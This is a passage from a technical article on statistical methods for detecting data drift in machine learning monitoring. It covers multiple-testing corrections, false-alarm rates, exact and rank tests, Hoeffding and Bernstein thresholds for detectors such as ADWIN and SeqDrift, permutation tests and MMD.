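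The extra power comes with a weaker guarantee. If many features have drifted, the procedure can often flag a stable one too, as long as the share of flags that are false is small on average. On a drift-free day, every flag is false, so that share is 100% whenever there are any flags. To keep the average share at 5%, the procedure must flag something on at most 5% of such days. For a team that only wants to know whether anything has drifted today, it therefore protects against false alarms about as well as Bonferroni does. Unlike Bonferroni's, however, the procedure's guarantee assumes that the test statistics are independent.

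Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL0 has a worst-case false discovery rate and family-wise error rate of 100%. Such a procedure will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever drifts, and every stream flagged at that alarm will then be a false discovery. A longer ARL0 only delays this. Controlling the false discovery rate at each fixed date doesn't prevent it either, because the data determine the date of the first alarm.

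Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, and call this ratio error over patience. If the ratio is at most α, a team that monitors for B observations on average has a false discovery rate of at most αB. To keep the rate to at most 5% over an average of 400 observations, the team sets α = 0.05/400 = 0.000125.

Their procedure computes a CUSUM-like evidence statistic for each of K streams, and flags r streams if at least r of the statistics reach K/(αr). With 100 streams, flagging one stream requires a value of 800,000, while flagging ten requires 80,000 in each. Streams can reach these high thresholds because the evidence grows exponentially after a drift. If the mean of normally distributed data rises by half a standard deviation, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.125 per observation on average. A stream then takes roughly 109 observations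 to reach the higher threshold and 90 to reach the lower one.

Halme and Koivunen point out that ordinary control of the false discovery rate at all times requires thresholds that rise as monitoring continues. If the drift comes late, the threshold is already high and detection can be very slow.

### A constant chance of a false alarm

When a stream has no planned end, the designer can't divide the error rate by the number of tests. A common alternative is to fix the probability of a false alarm at each step, given that there has been none so far. If W_t is the test statistic at step t and h_t its threshold, then without drift

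P(W_t > h_t | no earlier alarm) = α for every t.

The number of steps until the first false alarm then has a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls until a die shows a six. Its mean, the ARL0, is 1/α, as *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) notes.

With α = 0.001, the ARL0 is 1,000 observations, but the first false alarm often comes sooner. The chance of one within the first 1,000 observations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Half of all drift-free streams have one within 693 observations, and 5% have one within about 50.

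*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* distinguishes a long ARL0 from a small probability of a false alarm before a chosen horizon and from a small probability of ever raising one. A small enough constant α can limit the probability of a false alarm before the horizon. For an overall probability of 5% over n steps, *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) sets the probability at each step to 1 − 0.95^(1/n). Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.0051%, which corresponds to an ARL0 of about 19,500. With any constant α above zero, however, the probability of eventually raising a false alarm is 100%, so keeping it lower requires a different kind of detector, such as a martingale test.

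Ackerman and colleagues use constant-probability thresholds in the change point model. After each observation, the model splits the data so far at every possible point, compares the two parts with a two-sample test, and takes the largest difference as its statistic. The thresholds rise over time, probably because the number of possible splits grows.

Designers usually find such thresholds by simulation. Each threshold applies only to streams that haven't yet raised an alarm, so fewer simulated streams remain at each step. With α = 0.001, only 37% remain after 1,000 steps. The designer has to start with about 27,000 streams to have 10,000 left at that point, of which about ten will exceed the next threshold. The work is worthwhile if the same thresholds suit many different streams. *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree* (Frittoli, Carrera and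 Boracchi, 2022) presents a detector, QT-EWMA, designed to allow this.

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, compared the change point model with uncorrected repeated tests. In each of 15 streams, images of one class, such as animals, gradually gave way to images of another, starting at batch 60 of 120. Both methods tested the cosine distance between each batch's average features, taken from inside the classifier, and those of the training images. Uncorrected tests on a sliding window detected the drift after an average of 12.6 batches, but an average of 32% of their alarms were false. The change point model took an average of 18.1 batches and raised no false alarms. The paper's algorithm outline sets α to 0.05, but the experiment must have used a stricter level, because at 0.05 the 35 tests before the drift would have produced a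 false alarm in 83% of streams.

If a detector tests batches of v observations, its ARL0 in observations is v/α, so the designer should choose

α = v/ARL0.

For batches of 100 and an ARL0 of 10,000 observations, α is 1%. Increasing the batch size to 500 while keeping α at 1% raises the ARL0 to 50,000. The formula can also be combined with a Bonferroni correction. A team that tests 14 features once a day and accepts one false alarm a year needs a daily α of 1/365, which leaves about 0.02% for each feature.

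When windows overlap and each test exceeds a fixed threshold with probability α, the ARL0 differs from 1/α. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) derives a lower bound of roughly 1/(4α) and an upper bound of roughly N₀/α, where N₀ is the window length. The upper bound makes sense because tests N₀ observations apart share no data. For α = 0.001 and windows of 100, the ARL0 could be between about 250 and 100,000. It is usually above 1/α because false alarms from overlapping windows come in runs, but finding its value requires simulation.

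### Why strict thresholds depend more on the assumed distribution

All these corrections push the threshold further into the tail of the null distribution, where the inaccuracy of the normal approximation then matters more. Suppose a designer counts the errors of the classifier with a 10% error rate in separate windows of 100 predictions, and sets the alarm level using Bonferroni and the normal approximation to keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The table compares the rate the designer expects with the true rate from the binomial distribution.

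| Windows covered | Level per test | Alarm at | Expected family-wise error rate | True family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 errors | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 14 | 0.36% | 19 errors | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 420 | 0.012% | 22 errors | 2.6% | 12% |

The approximation is good enough for one window, but for 420 the true rate is almost five times the expected one. Raising the alarm threshold by a single error, to 23, would bring the rate back under 5%. A wrong standard deviation also matters more at such strict significance levels. If the true value is 20% larger than the assumed one, an intended level of 0.012% becomes 0.11%, nine times as high as intended.

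Larger samples allow many more simultaneous tests. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, studied N simultaneous tests of Student's t type, each on a sample of size n. They show that thresholds from the normal or t distribution keep the overall error rate accurate as long as log N grows more slowly than n^(1/3). With bootstrap thresholds, log N can grow almost as fast as n^(1/2). But these are growth rates for large n, so an engineer with windows of 100 can't use them to work out how many tests are safe.

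### Five detectors over 30 days

Singh's experiment tested PSI and four other detectors on 14 census features over 30 drift-free days, with batch sizes from 50 to 500 and five random seeds. PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test check each feature separately. The other three check all the features together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples through the similarities between their records, and least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the difference between their densities. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new data from reference data and raises an alarm if the classifier separates them too well.

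The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm. The last column shows how often each detector raised an alarm after Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 20 years, with batches of 200.

| Detector | Batch 50 | Batch 100 | Batch 150 | Batch 200 | Batch 400 | Drift days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, cut-off 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
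| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 46% |

With batches of 50, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days, and the number of features explains much of this. By the chi-square formula, a feature with ten bins has a 35% chance of exceeding the cut-off at this batch size. With 14 independent features, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 99.8%.

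The results for the other detectors are harder to trust. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD and LSDD. But the paper's tables list the same counts and standard deviations with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes. Singh also misstates the corrected level, giving 0.05/14 as about 0.007 instead of 0.0036.

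The counts labelled as uncorrected are suspiciously low too. MMD and LSDD each run one test a day, so at a level of 5% they should each raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Averaged over the ten batch sizes, they raised 0.18 and 0.34. A level of 0.007 would give about 0.2, so both sets of figures may well come from the corrected runs. (MMD and LSDD didn't need the correction, because each tests all 14 features jointly in a single test.) The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test should have raised a false alarm on about 15 days if the features were independent and continuous. Many census features have only a few distinct values, which lowers the test's false-alarm rate, but that alone is unlikely to reduce the count to 0.2.

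The drift-free batches all came from the reference data, so they also lacked the variation of real traffic, such as differences between weekdays and weekends. The same detectors would probably raise more false alarms in practice. The PSI result is still convincing, because PSI raised 30 false alarms in 30 days even under these favourable conditions.

### Drifts that no single feature shows

Tests of individual features cannot detect drift that leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged, whatever significance level they use. For example, two features might each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, but always agree before the drift and always disagree after it. Testing each feature separately would miss this change however much data was available.

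*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) describes TRIPODD, a method that tests features one at a time to show which of them caused a drift. The paper acknowledges that TRIPODD misses a drift if only a combination of features has changed, but considers this a rather special case in tables of meaningful, uncorrelated features. It suggests treating correlated features as one group. That works if the groups are known in advance, but a drift can also create a correlation between features that had none.

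*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared column-by-column tests with joint tests on 20 artificial streams from five families. In these streams, the labelling rule changes while the input distribution stays the same. The tests included the class label as an extra column. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on separate columns, with a Bonferroni correction, found the drift in three families but in none of the streams from the other two, SINE and MIXED. Four joint tests, including MMD, found it in every stream.

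Pullu and colleagues caution that the joint tests may have detected a change in the share of each class rather than a change in the relation between inputs and labels. They didn't run the tests with the label column removed or shuffled, which would have distinguished the two. For SINE, a change in the relation is more likely. The single-column tests included the label, and their p-value stayed near 1 even with windows of 5,000 records, so the class shares can't have changed much.

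They then injected drift into an artificial label in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The single-column tests raised an alarm at every position in the stream, with or without drift, because of two identifier columns. The way the samples were taken made these columns' values differ between the reference sample and the rest of the stream. The largest gap between cumulative distributions was about 0.20 for these columns and 0.06 for the drifting label. Both gaps exceed the corrected threshold, which is about 0.02 by the standard formula for samples of this size (10,000 and 20,000 rows), so the tests could also have detected the drift in the label.

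Joint tests didn't solve this problem by themselves. Ordinary MMD raised an alarm at 98% of the positions without drift, and a joint test based on random projections raised one at all of them. The best results came from a faster approximation of MMD that used every row and had a threshold calibrated on 29 drift-free positions. It raised false alarms at 3.2% of the positions without drift, a rate that is slightly too low because some of those positions were also used for calibration. The approximation detected all four strong drifts, with alarms at 80% of the drifted positions on average, but none of the weak ones, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

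Joint tests can also miss drifts that a single-feature test detects easily, as MMD did when Singh shifted only the age feature. A monitor can run both kinds of test and divide the error rate between them. With 14 features and an intended rate of 5%, the joint test could have a level of 2.5% and each feature's test a level of 0.18%. Splitting the rate this way lowers the power of a feature's own test from 62% to 54% for a drift that raises its statistic by three standard deviations.

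## Replacing the assumption when two windows are compared

A detector that compares an older window with a recent one can often avoid normal and chi-square approximations. It can count the possible outcomes exactly, replace the data with their ranks, use an inequality that holds for every distribution, or shuffle the data to estimate how the statistic varies without drift. Each method still relies on assumptions and reduces power, adds computing time, or does both.

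### Exact tests for error counts

Nishida and Yamauchi (2007), in *Detecting Concept Drift Using Statistical Testing*, proposed STEPD (Statistical Test of Equal Proportions). It compares a classifier's accuracy on its latest 30 predictions with its accuracy on all the earlier ones. If r_o of the n_o older predictions and r_r of the n_r recent ones are correct, the statistic is

T = (|r_o/n_o − r_r/n_r| − 0.5(1/n_o + 1/n_r)) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_o + 1/n_r)),

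where p̂ is the share of correct predictions in both windows together. The denominator is the standard error of the difference when nothing has changed. The term with 0.5 is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts change in whole steps. STEPD looks up T in the normal distribution and signals drift if the p-value is below 0.003.

The usual rule for this test requires at least five errors and five correct predictions in each window, but an accurate classifier rarely makes five errors in 30 predictions. Suppose it made 10 errors in 1,000 older predictions and 3 in the latest 30. Then T = 0.0728/0.0207 = 3.52, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0002, and STEPD raises an alarm.

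Fisher's exact test needs no normal approximation. If nothing has changed, the 13 errors are equally likely to be any 13 of the 1,030 predictions. The probability that exactly k of them are among the latest 30 is therefore

C(13, k) × C(1017, 30 − k) / C(1030, 30),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for k = 3 and above gives a p-value of 0.005, so the exact test doesn't raise an alarm at STEPD's level.

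When errors are rare, the total sample size is a poor guide to choosing between an exact test and an approximation. LibreTexts' *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends the exact test for total samples below 1,000 and the chi-square test or G-test for larger ones. By that rule, the approximation would be acceptable here, even though the recent window should contain only 0.38 errors on average.

In this example, the normal distribution gives a p-value more than 20 times too small, but the false-alarm rate is close to the intended 0.3%. If the true error rate is 1%, the classifier makes three or more errors in 30 predictions 0.33% of the time. The rates are close only by coincidence, because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of errors. With 4 errors in 1,000 older predictions, two recent errors are enough for an alarm, and at a true error rate of 0.4% that happens 0.65% of the time, more than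 twice the intended rate.

Fisher's test has the opposite fault. In the first example it signals drift only at four recent errors, which occur just 0.02% of the time when the true error rate is 1%. Three errors would be slightly too common for the intended level, and no threshold lies between three and four. "Exact" therefore means that the false-alarm rate is at most the intended one, and with small counts it can be far lower.

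### The Fisher-based detectors

Nishida and Yamauchi knew that their statistic is unreliable for very small windows, but considered Fisher's test too computationally demanding to run after every prediction. Cabral (2017), in *Testes Estatísticos e Detecções de Mudanças de Conceitos em Fluxos de Dados*, reduced the computation by scaling the older window down to 30 predictions with the same share of errors, rounding the error count to a whole number. The detector then needs no factorial larger than 60! and can calculate them all in advance. Cabral and Barros (2018) later presented the approach in a journal article, *Concept drift detection based on Fisher's Exact test*.

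The thesis describes three detectors. FTDD always uses Fisher's test. FPDD uses it only when a window has fewer than five errors or five correct predictions, and otherwise uses STEPD's test. FSDD follows the same rule but replaces STEPD's test with a chi-square test. Cabral compared them with other detectors on six kinds of artificial stream, each with four abrupt drifts and 40 repetitions. The table shows averages over the six kinds for streams of 100,000 observations and a naive Bayes classifier. (FPDD and FSDD each have two versions with similar results, and the table uses the second.)

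| Detector | Drifts found, out of 160 | False alarms in 40 runs | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPD | 119 | 1,675 | 7% |
| ADWIN | 112 | 1,729 | 6% |
| FSDD | 95 | 79 | 55% |
| FTDD | 87 | 47 | 65% |
| FPDD | 87 | 46 | 66% |

FPDD ranked first on a measure that combines false alarms and missed drifts, although its lead over STEPD was not statistically significant. The classifier was more accurate with FPDD on the LED stream, which simulates a faulty digital display (72.9% against 69.3% with STEPD), but more accurate with STEPD on the SEA stream (87.3% against 85.0% with FPDD).

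The exact test probably accounts for little of the fall in false alarms. A proportion based on 1,000 predictions is much more precise than one based on 30, and scaling down the older window discards that extra precision. Cabral assumed that the scaling would do no harm because the tests depend on proportions. However, it makes the assumed standard error √(2/30) / √(1/30 + 1/1000), or 1.39, times the true one. STEPD's two-sided level of 0.3% corresponds to 2.97 standard errors, so after scaling, a difference must reach 4.1 true standard errors to be significant. By the normal approximation, this lowers the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 85.

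The experiments fit that estimate. Over 40 runs, the longer streams contain 3.2 million more predictions than the streams of 20,000 observations. STEPD raised 1,241 more false alarms on the longer streams, or one per 2,600 extra predictions. FPDD raised only 12 more, or one per 267,000, about a hundredth of STEPD's increase. A stricter significance level for STEPD might have achieved much the same result.

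Scaling makes drift especially hard to detect when errors are rare. In the example with 10 errors in 1,000, the scaled older window has 0.3 errors, which rounds to 0, so FTDD compares 0 errors in 30 with 3 in 30. It calculates the p-value as twice the probability of that one outcome, which gives 0.24, instead of adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme. FTDD would need nine recent errors to signal drift, while Fisher's test on the full data needs four. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, a window of 30 has at least four errors 35% of the time, but at least nine only 0.2% of the time.

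In Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of five detectors that monitor errors in a similar way, FTDD gave the best average results on abrupt artificial drifts and the worst on real data. A test that responds only to large jumps could produce that pattern.

The scaling is also unnecessary, since a program can store the logarithms of factorials and add one new value per prediction. Seldon's *Fisher's Exact Test*, the documentation for a current software package, describes a detector that applies the test to the full reference data. The detector is one-sided by default, so with errors coded as 1 it responds only when errors become more common. STEPD and the three Fisher-based detectors also respond to improvements. A classifier that is still learning improves without any drift, so the one-sided version is usually better.

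### Rank tests

Fisher's test works on counts. For measurements such as a sensor reading or a model's confidence, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test pools the two windows, sorts all the values and adds up the ranks of those from one window. If the recent values have risen, their rank sum will be unusually large.

Suppose each window has three observations. Without drift, the three recent ones are equally likely to occupy any three of the six ranks. There are 20 possible sets of ranks, so the probability that the recent values are the three largest is 1/20. This holds for any continuous distribution, however skewed, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order. For larger windows, when n₁ recent observations are ranked together with n₂ older ones, the sum of the recent ranks is approximately normal, with mean n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/2 and variance n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12. This normal distribution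 approximates the known distribution of the rank sum, so using it doesn't require assuming a shape for the data's distribution.

The argument fails for the data that the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test Drift Detector (WSTD) monitors, because it requires every value to have its own rank. Khan and Sadaoui describe WSTD as a close relative of STEPD that applies the rank-sum test to a classifier's correct and wrong predictions. Each prediction takes one of two values, so almost all of them are tied. If tied values share their average rank, as is usual, the true variance of the rank sum is about 3p(1 − p) times the variance given by the formula, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, this factor is 0.27, so the true standard deviation is 52% of the assumed one.

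The variance formula in Khan and Sadaoui's survey has no correction for ties. With 100 errors in 1,000 older predictions, a detector using this formula needs 13 errors in the latest 30 predictions to signal drift at a two-sided level of 0.003, while STEPD needs nine. At a steady error rate of 10%, 13 or more errors occur in about two of every million windows, so the detector almost never raises a false alarm but misses many drifts.

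Correcting the variance makes the rank-sum test on errors almost identical to STEPD's test without its continuity correction, so ranks don't help when the data have only two values. They are useful for continuous measurements, but don't solve the problem of repeated tests. The uncorrected tests that raised so many false alarms in Ackerman and colleagues' experiment with images were rank-sum tests, also called Mann–Whitney tests.

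### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The rank-sum test responds mainly to a general shift up or down, so it can miss a change in spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect any change in the distribution of a single variable, given enough data. Its statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, also depends only on the order of the pooled values.

To compute the test statistic for two windows of 30 values, we sort all 60 values together and go through them from lowest to highest. We start at zero and move up one step for each recent value and down one step for each older one. The statistic is the greatest distance from zero, divided by 30. Without drift, all C(60, 30) sequences of steps are equally likely, whatever continuous distribution the data follow, so we can calculate the null distribution by counting sequences.

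*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) introduces KSWIN, a drift detector based on the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. KSWIN keeps a sliding window and compares the newest r = 30 observations with 30 drawn at random from the rest. It tests each feature separately and signals drift if the largest gap between the two samples' empirical distribution functions exceeds √(−ln(α)/r) for any feature. The usual formula for a two-sided test has ln(α/2) in place of ln(α). Counting the possible orderings of the 60 observations shows that an intended level of 5% gives a false-alarm rate of 7.1% per test. At the stricter level that KSWIN uses, 0.01%, the rate is 0.009%, because the gap can change only in steps of 1/30.

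The strict level comes from a faulty correction for multiple tests. Raab and colleagues give it as 0.05/60 = 0.0001, but 0.05/60 is about 0.0008. Their formula also divides by the size of the window instead of the number of tests. At a level of 0.0001, the gap must reach 17/30. For a normally distributed feature, the true gap is that large only if the mean shifts by about 1.6 standard deviations.

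Random sampling of the older data has drawbacks too. KSWIN draws a new sample after every observation, so it tests much the same recent window several times, and each test can raise a false alarm. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can also miss drift in a stream that keeps switching between the same concepts, because the older sample and the recent window may contain the same mixture. They are not very worried about false alarms because, they argue, retraining their particular classifier after one does no harm, but an operator who has to investigate each alarm would still have reason to worry.

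Ties make the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too conservative. Khan and Sadaoui describe KSWIN as comparing windows of errors, for which the test statistic is the difference between the two error rates. At an error rate of 10%, a test with an intended level of 5% requires a difference of more than four standard deviations, so the true false-alarm rate is far below 5%.

Testing several features together is harder because points in a plane have no single natural order. The null distribution of a two-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic therefore depends on how the features are related. KSWIN avoids this by testing features one at a time, and Raab and colleagues assume that the features are independent.

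Testing each feature separately still misses changes in the relation between features. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, prove that no later processing can recover the missed changes. Reducing the data to principal components can also lose a drift permanently, because the method discards directions with little variance and the drift may affect only those. Hinder et al. show that projecting the data onto random directions can reveal any drift in bounded data, but find that this works poorly with many features.

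### Thresholds from Hoeffding's inequality

Concentration inequalities limit how far an average can stray from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent observations between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's errors. Its derivation starts from the fact that, for any s > 0, an average x̄ can exceed its expected value μ by ε only if e^(sn(x̄ − μ)) is at least e^(snε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the first quantity divided by the second. For one observation X between 0 and 1, the expected value of e^(s(X − μ)) is at most e^(s²/8). Multiplying over n independent observations gives

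P(x̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(ns²/8 − snε).

The right side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the intended false-alarm rate α gives the threshold

ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The formula does not depend on the variance or shape of the distribution, and it is valid for any n, including very small windows. Its drawback is that it has to cover the worst case, in which half the observations are 0 and half are 1. The observations from a classifier with few errors vary much less.

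Bernstein's inequality reduces this conservatism by including the variance σ². It replaces the bound e^(−2nε²) with e^(−nε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3)). But it requires the true variance, which is rarely known. An empirical version uses a variance estimated from the data, but its threshold is higher. The table compares the thresholds for 1,000 predictions, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and an expected error rate of 5%.

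| Threshold based on | Rise in error rate needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.021 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 0.028 |
| Bernstein, variance estimated | 0.045 |
| Hoeffding | 0.059 |

If the true error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the normal threshold detects the change in 84% of such windows and Hoeffding's in 0.04%. To lower Hoeffding's threshold to 0.021, the detector would need about 7,600 predictions instead of 1,000.

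These inequalities also apply only to averages of bounded values, so they can't set a threshold for a regression model's squared errors unless the errors have a known maximum. A detector that compares averages misses changes that leave the average the same.

### HDDM and its relatives

*Learning with Online Drift Detection* uses Hoeffding's inequality to test for changes in the mean of a performance measure, which is the approach behind the detector HDDM. One version of HDDM compares plain averages, and another gives recent results more weight. For a weighted average with weights vᵢ that sum to 1, a similar bound holds with n replaced by 1/Σvᵢ². An average with most of its weight on the latest few results therefore needs as high a threshold as a very short window.

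Hoeffding's inequality doesn't correct for a badly chosen baseline. The related detector FHDDM compares the error rate in a sliding window with the lowest rate in any window so far. The inequality bounds the distance from a fixed mean, but the lowest rate among many windows is likely to be low partly by chance, as in DDM. With a window of 100 predictions and α = 0.001, the threshold is a difference of 0.186. If the true error rate is 10%, the alarm level should be 28.6%, but a single window that happens to have 2% errors lowers it to 20.6%. The classifier reaches that level by chance in about 0.08% of windows, which is within the intended 0.1% only because the bound is so loose.

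### The two versions of ADWIN

ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older part of n₀ predictions and a newer part of n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. The window grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a drift, so the designer doesn't have to choose its length.

Khan and Sadaoui give ADWIN's threshold as

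ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)),

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the intended false-alarm rate for one round of splits. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and dividing δ by n allows for all the possible splits. Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of n₀ and n₁, but the inequality requires m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), which is half the harmonic mean. A program that used the full harmonic mean would have a threshold about 29% too low.

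This is the threshold of an early version that Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, call ADWIN0. Cabral tested ADWIN in MOA, a widely used program for data streams, and gives a different formula:

ε = √((2/m)σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′), with δ′ = δ/ln(n).

Here σ² is the variance observed in the window, and the default δ is 0.002. Pears and colleagues describe this version as using Bernstein's inequality, and it would be a valid Bernstein bound for one split if σ² were the true variance. But it uses the observed variance without the allowance for estimation error that the empirical Bernstein inequality requires, and it divides δ by ln(n) instead of n. The smaller divisor makes some sense because this version checks only a limited number of splits, but the proof for the original threshold no longer applies.

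The formula sets a higher threshold than an ordinary normal approximation because its first term is a larger multiple of the standard error and its second term raises the threshold further. The table compares thresholds for two parts of 1,000 predictions each, with a variance of 0.0475 (an error rate of 5%).

| Threshold | Difference in error rate needed |
|---|---|
| ADWIN0, Hoeffding | 0.123 |
| Bernstein with the true variance and δ/n | 0.072 |
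| ADWIN in MOA | 0.053 |
| Normal approximation with the same δ′ as MOA | 0.036 |

So ADWIN as commonly used is much more sensitive than the version with the proved guarantee, but still less sensitive than a normal test at the same level.

Even the proved guarantee is weak for a long stream. A false-alarm rate of at most 0.002 after each prediction guarantees an ARL0 of only about 250, because the chances of a false alarm could add up from one prediction to the next. ADWIN did better in Cabral's experiments, where the longer streams added about one false alarm per 2,700 extra predictions.

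In Iovine and colleagues' comparison of three classifiers, ADWIN averaged 4,365 to 9,728 observations between false alarms, compared with 28,891 to 91,195 for CUSUM. But it detected drift faster, with average delays of 405 to 603 observations, compared with 841 to 2,858 for CUSUM. Some of ADWIN's false alarms may reflect real changes in the error rate, since it also reacts when a classifier improves. Iovine and colleagues argue that detectors should respond only to rising errors, because only those require action.

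### SeqDrift and the estimated variance

Pears and colleagues developed SeqDrift1 and SeqDrift2 to reduce ADWIN's false alarms and computing time. Both wait for a new block of data (200 observations in the paper) and compare its mean with the mean of earlier data. They don't retest earlier split points, so they run far fewer tests than ADWIN.

SeqDrift1 keeps the most recent of the older data, while SeqDrift2 keeps a random sample, called a reservoir, of everything since the last detected drift. Once the reservoir is full, each new observation may replace a randomly chosen old one, with a probability that falls as the stream gets longer. During a slow drift, the reservoir still contains some data from before the change, which increases its contrast with the new block.

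The threshold for SeqDrift2 divides the allowed difference ε between the two means. With n_l observations in the reservoir and n_r in the new block, the new block's mean may stray by (1 − k)ε, where k = n_r/(n_l + n_r). Solving Bernstein's inequality for that distance gives

ε = (p + √(p² + 18σ²n_r p)) / (3(1 − k)n_r), with p = ln(4/δ).

The 4 accounts for two means that can each deviate in either direction. SeqDrift1 always sets k to one half. At an error rate of 5% and δ = 0.01, its threshold for a block of 200 is 0.129. SeqDrift2 with a reservoir of 800 lowers this to 0.080 because the mean of the larger reservoir is more reliable.

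Both detectors use the sample variance where the inequality requires the true variance. Pears and colleagues considered the empirical Bernstein inequality but rejected it because it would lengthen detection delays. They argue that 200 observations are enough to estimate the variance well. With that many observations from a normal distribution, the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the variance is only 1.39 times the lower limit.

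However, a classifier's errors aren't normally distributed. At a true error rate of 5%, a block of 200 usually has between 5 and 15 errors, which correspond to variances of 0.024 and 0.069, a ratio of 2.8. A block with few errors therefore gives a threshold that is too low, and the stated guarantee on false alarms no longer follows from Bernstein's inequality. SeqDrift may still work well, since the bound leaves some room for error. Pears and colleagues report fewer false alarms than ADWIN, with a competitive rate of true detections, but these are experimental results on particular streams and do not restore the guarantee.

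### Permutation tests

A permutation test like HLFR's can work with almost any test statistic, not only a classifier's error rate. The detector pools the two windows, shuffles the observations B times into two new windows of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic each time. If b of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).

If the observations are exchangeable and there is no drift, the real order is one of B + 1 equally likely orders, so the chance that its statistic is among the largest 5% is at most 5%. The observations don't have to be independent. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor adds the same random amount to every reading in both windows. The readings are correlated, but every order is still equally likely. Dependence between neighbouring observations, as in the autocorrelated series above, breaks exchangeability, so the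 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

Fisher's exact test is a permutation test that counts every arrangement instead of sampling them. Online Statistics Education's *Fisher Exact Test* gives an example in which three of four people in an experimental group solved an anagram and none of four in a control group did. If the group made no difference, the solvers could be any three of the eight people, which gives 56 possibilities. In four of them, all three solvers are in the experimental group, so the one-sided p-value is 4/56, or 7.1%.

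Small windows also limit how low the p-value can go. Ten observations can be split into two windows of five in only 252 ways. Even if every recent value is higher than every older one, a one-sided test has a p-value of 1/252, or 0.4%, which is too high to trigger an alarm at STEPD's level of 0.3%.

### How many shuffles a strict level needs

With B shuffles, p can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so the minimum with 999 shuffles is 0.001. A monitor that uses the Bonferroni level for 14 features over 30 days, 0.00012, could then never raise an alarm, however large the drift. The table gives the smallest B that makes an alarm possible.

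| Setting | Level per test | Shuffles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, one day | 0.05/14 | 279 |
| STEPD's drift level | 0.003 | 333 |
| 14 features, 30 days | 0.05/420 | 8,399 |
| LFR's level in artificial streams | 0.00001 | 99,999 |

The 420 tests would together take about 3.5 million shuffles, even at the minimum of 8,399 each. With that minimum, the detector raises an alarm only if no shuffle reaches the real statistic. Suppose the exact p-value, from every possible arrangement, is 0.0001, which should trigger an alarm. The probability that no shuffle reaches the real statistic is 0.9999^8399, or 43%, so the detector would miss this drift 57% of the time. With ten times as many shuffles, it would raise an alarm about 70% of the time.

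A detector can save work on ordinary windows by stopping early. If 10 of the first 100 shuffles reach the real statistic, the p-value is clearly far above 0.0001. Only windows that look unusual need the full number of shuffles. Another shortcut is to fit a curve to the tail of the shuffled statistics, but this brings back an assumed distribution where errors matter most.

### Kernel tests

Kernel tests are a natural use for permutation because the null distribution of their statistic depends on the data in a complicated way. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the similarity between records with a function called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

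k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)),

which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width h sets how quickly that happens. If x and x′ are two older records, and y and y′ two recent ones,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, because records from different windows are then as similar as records from the same window.

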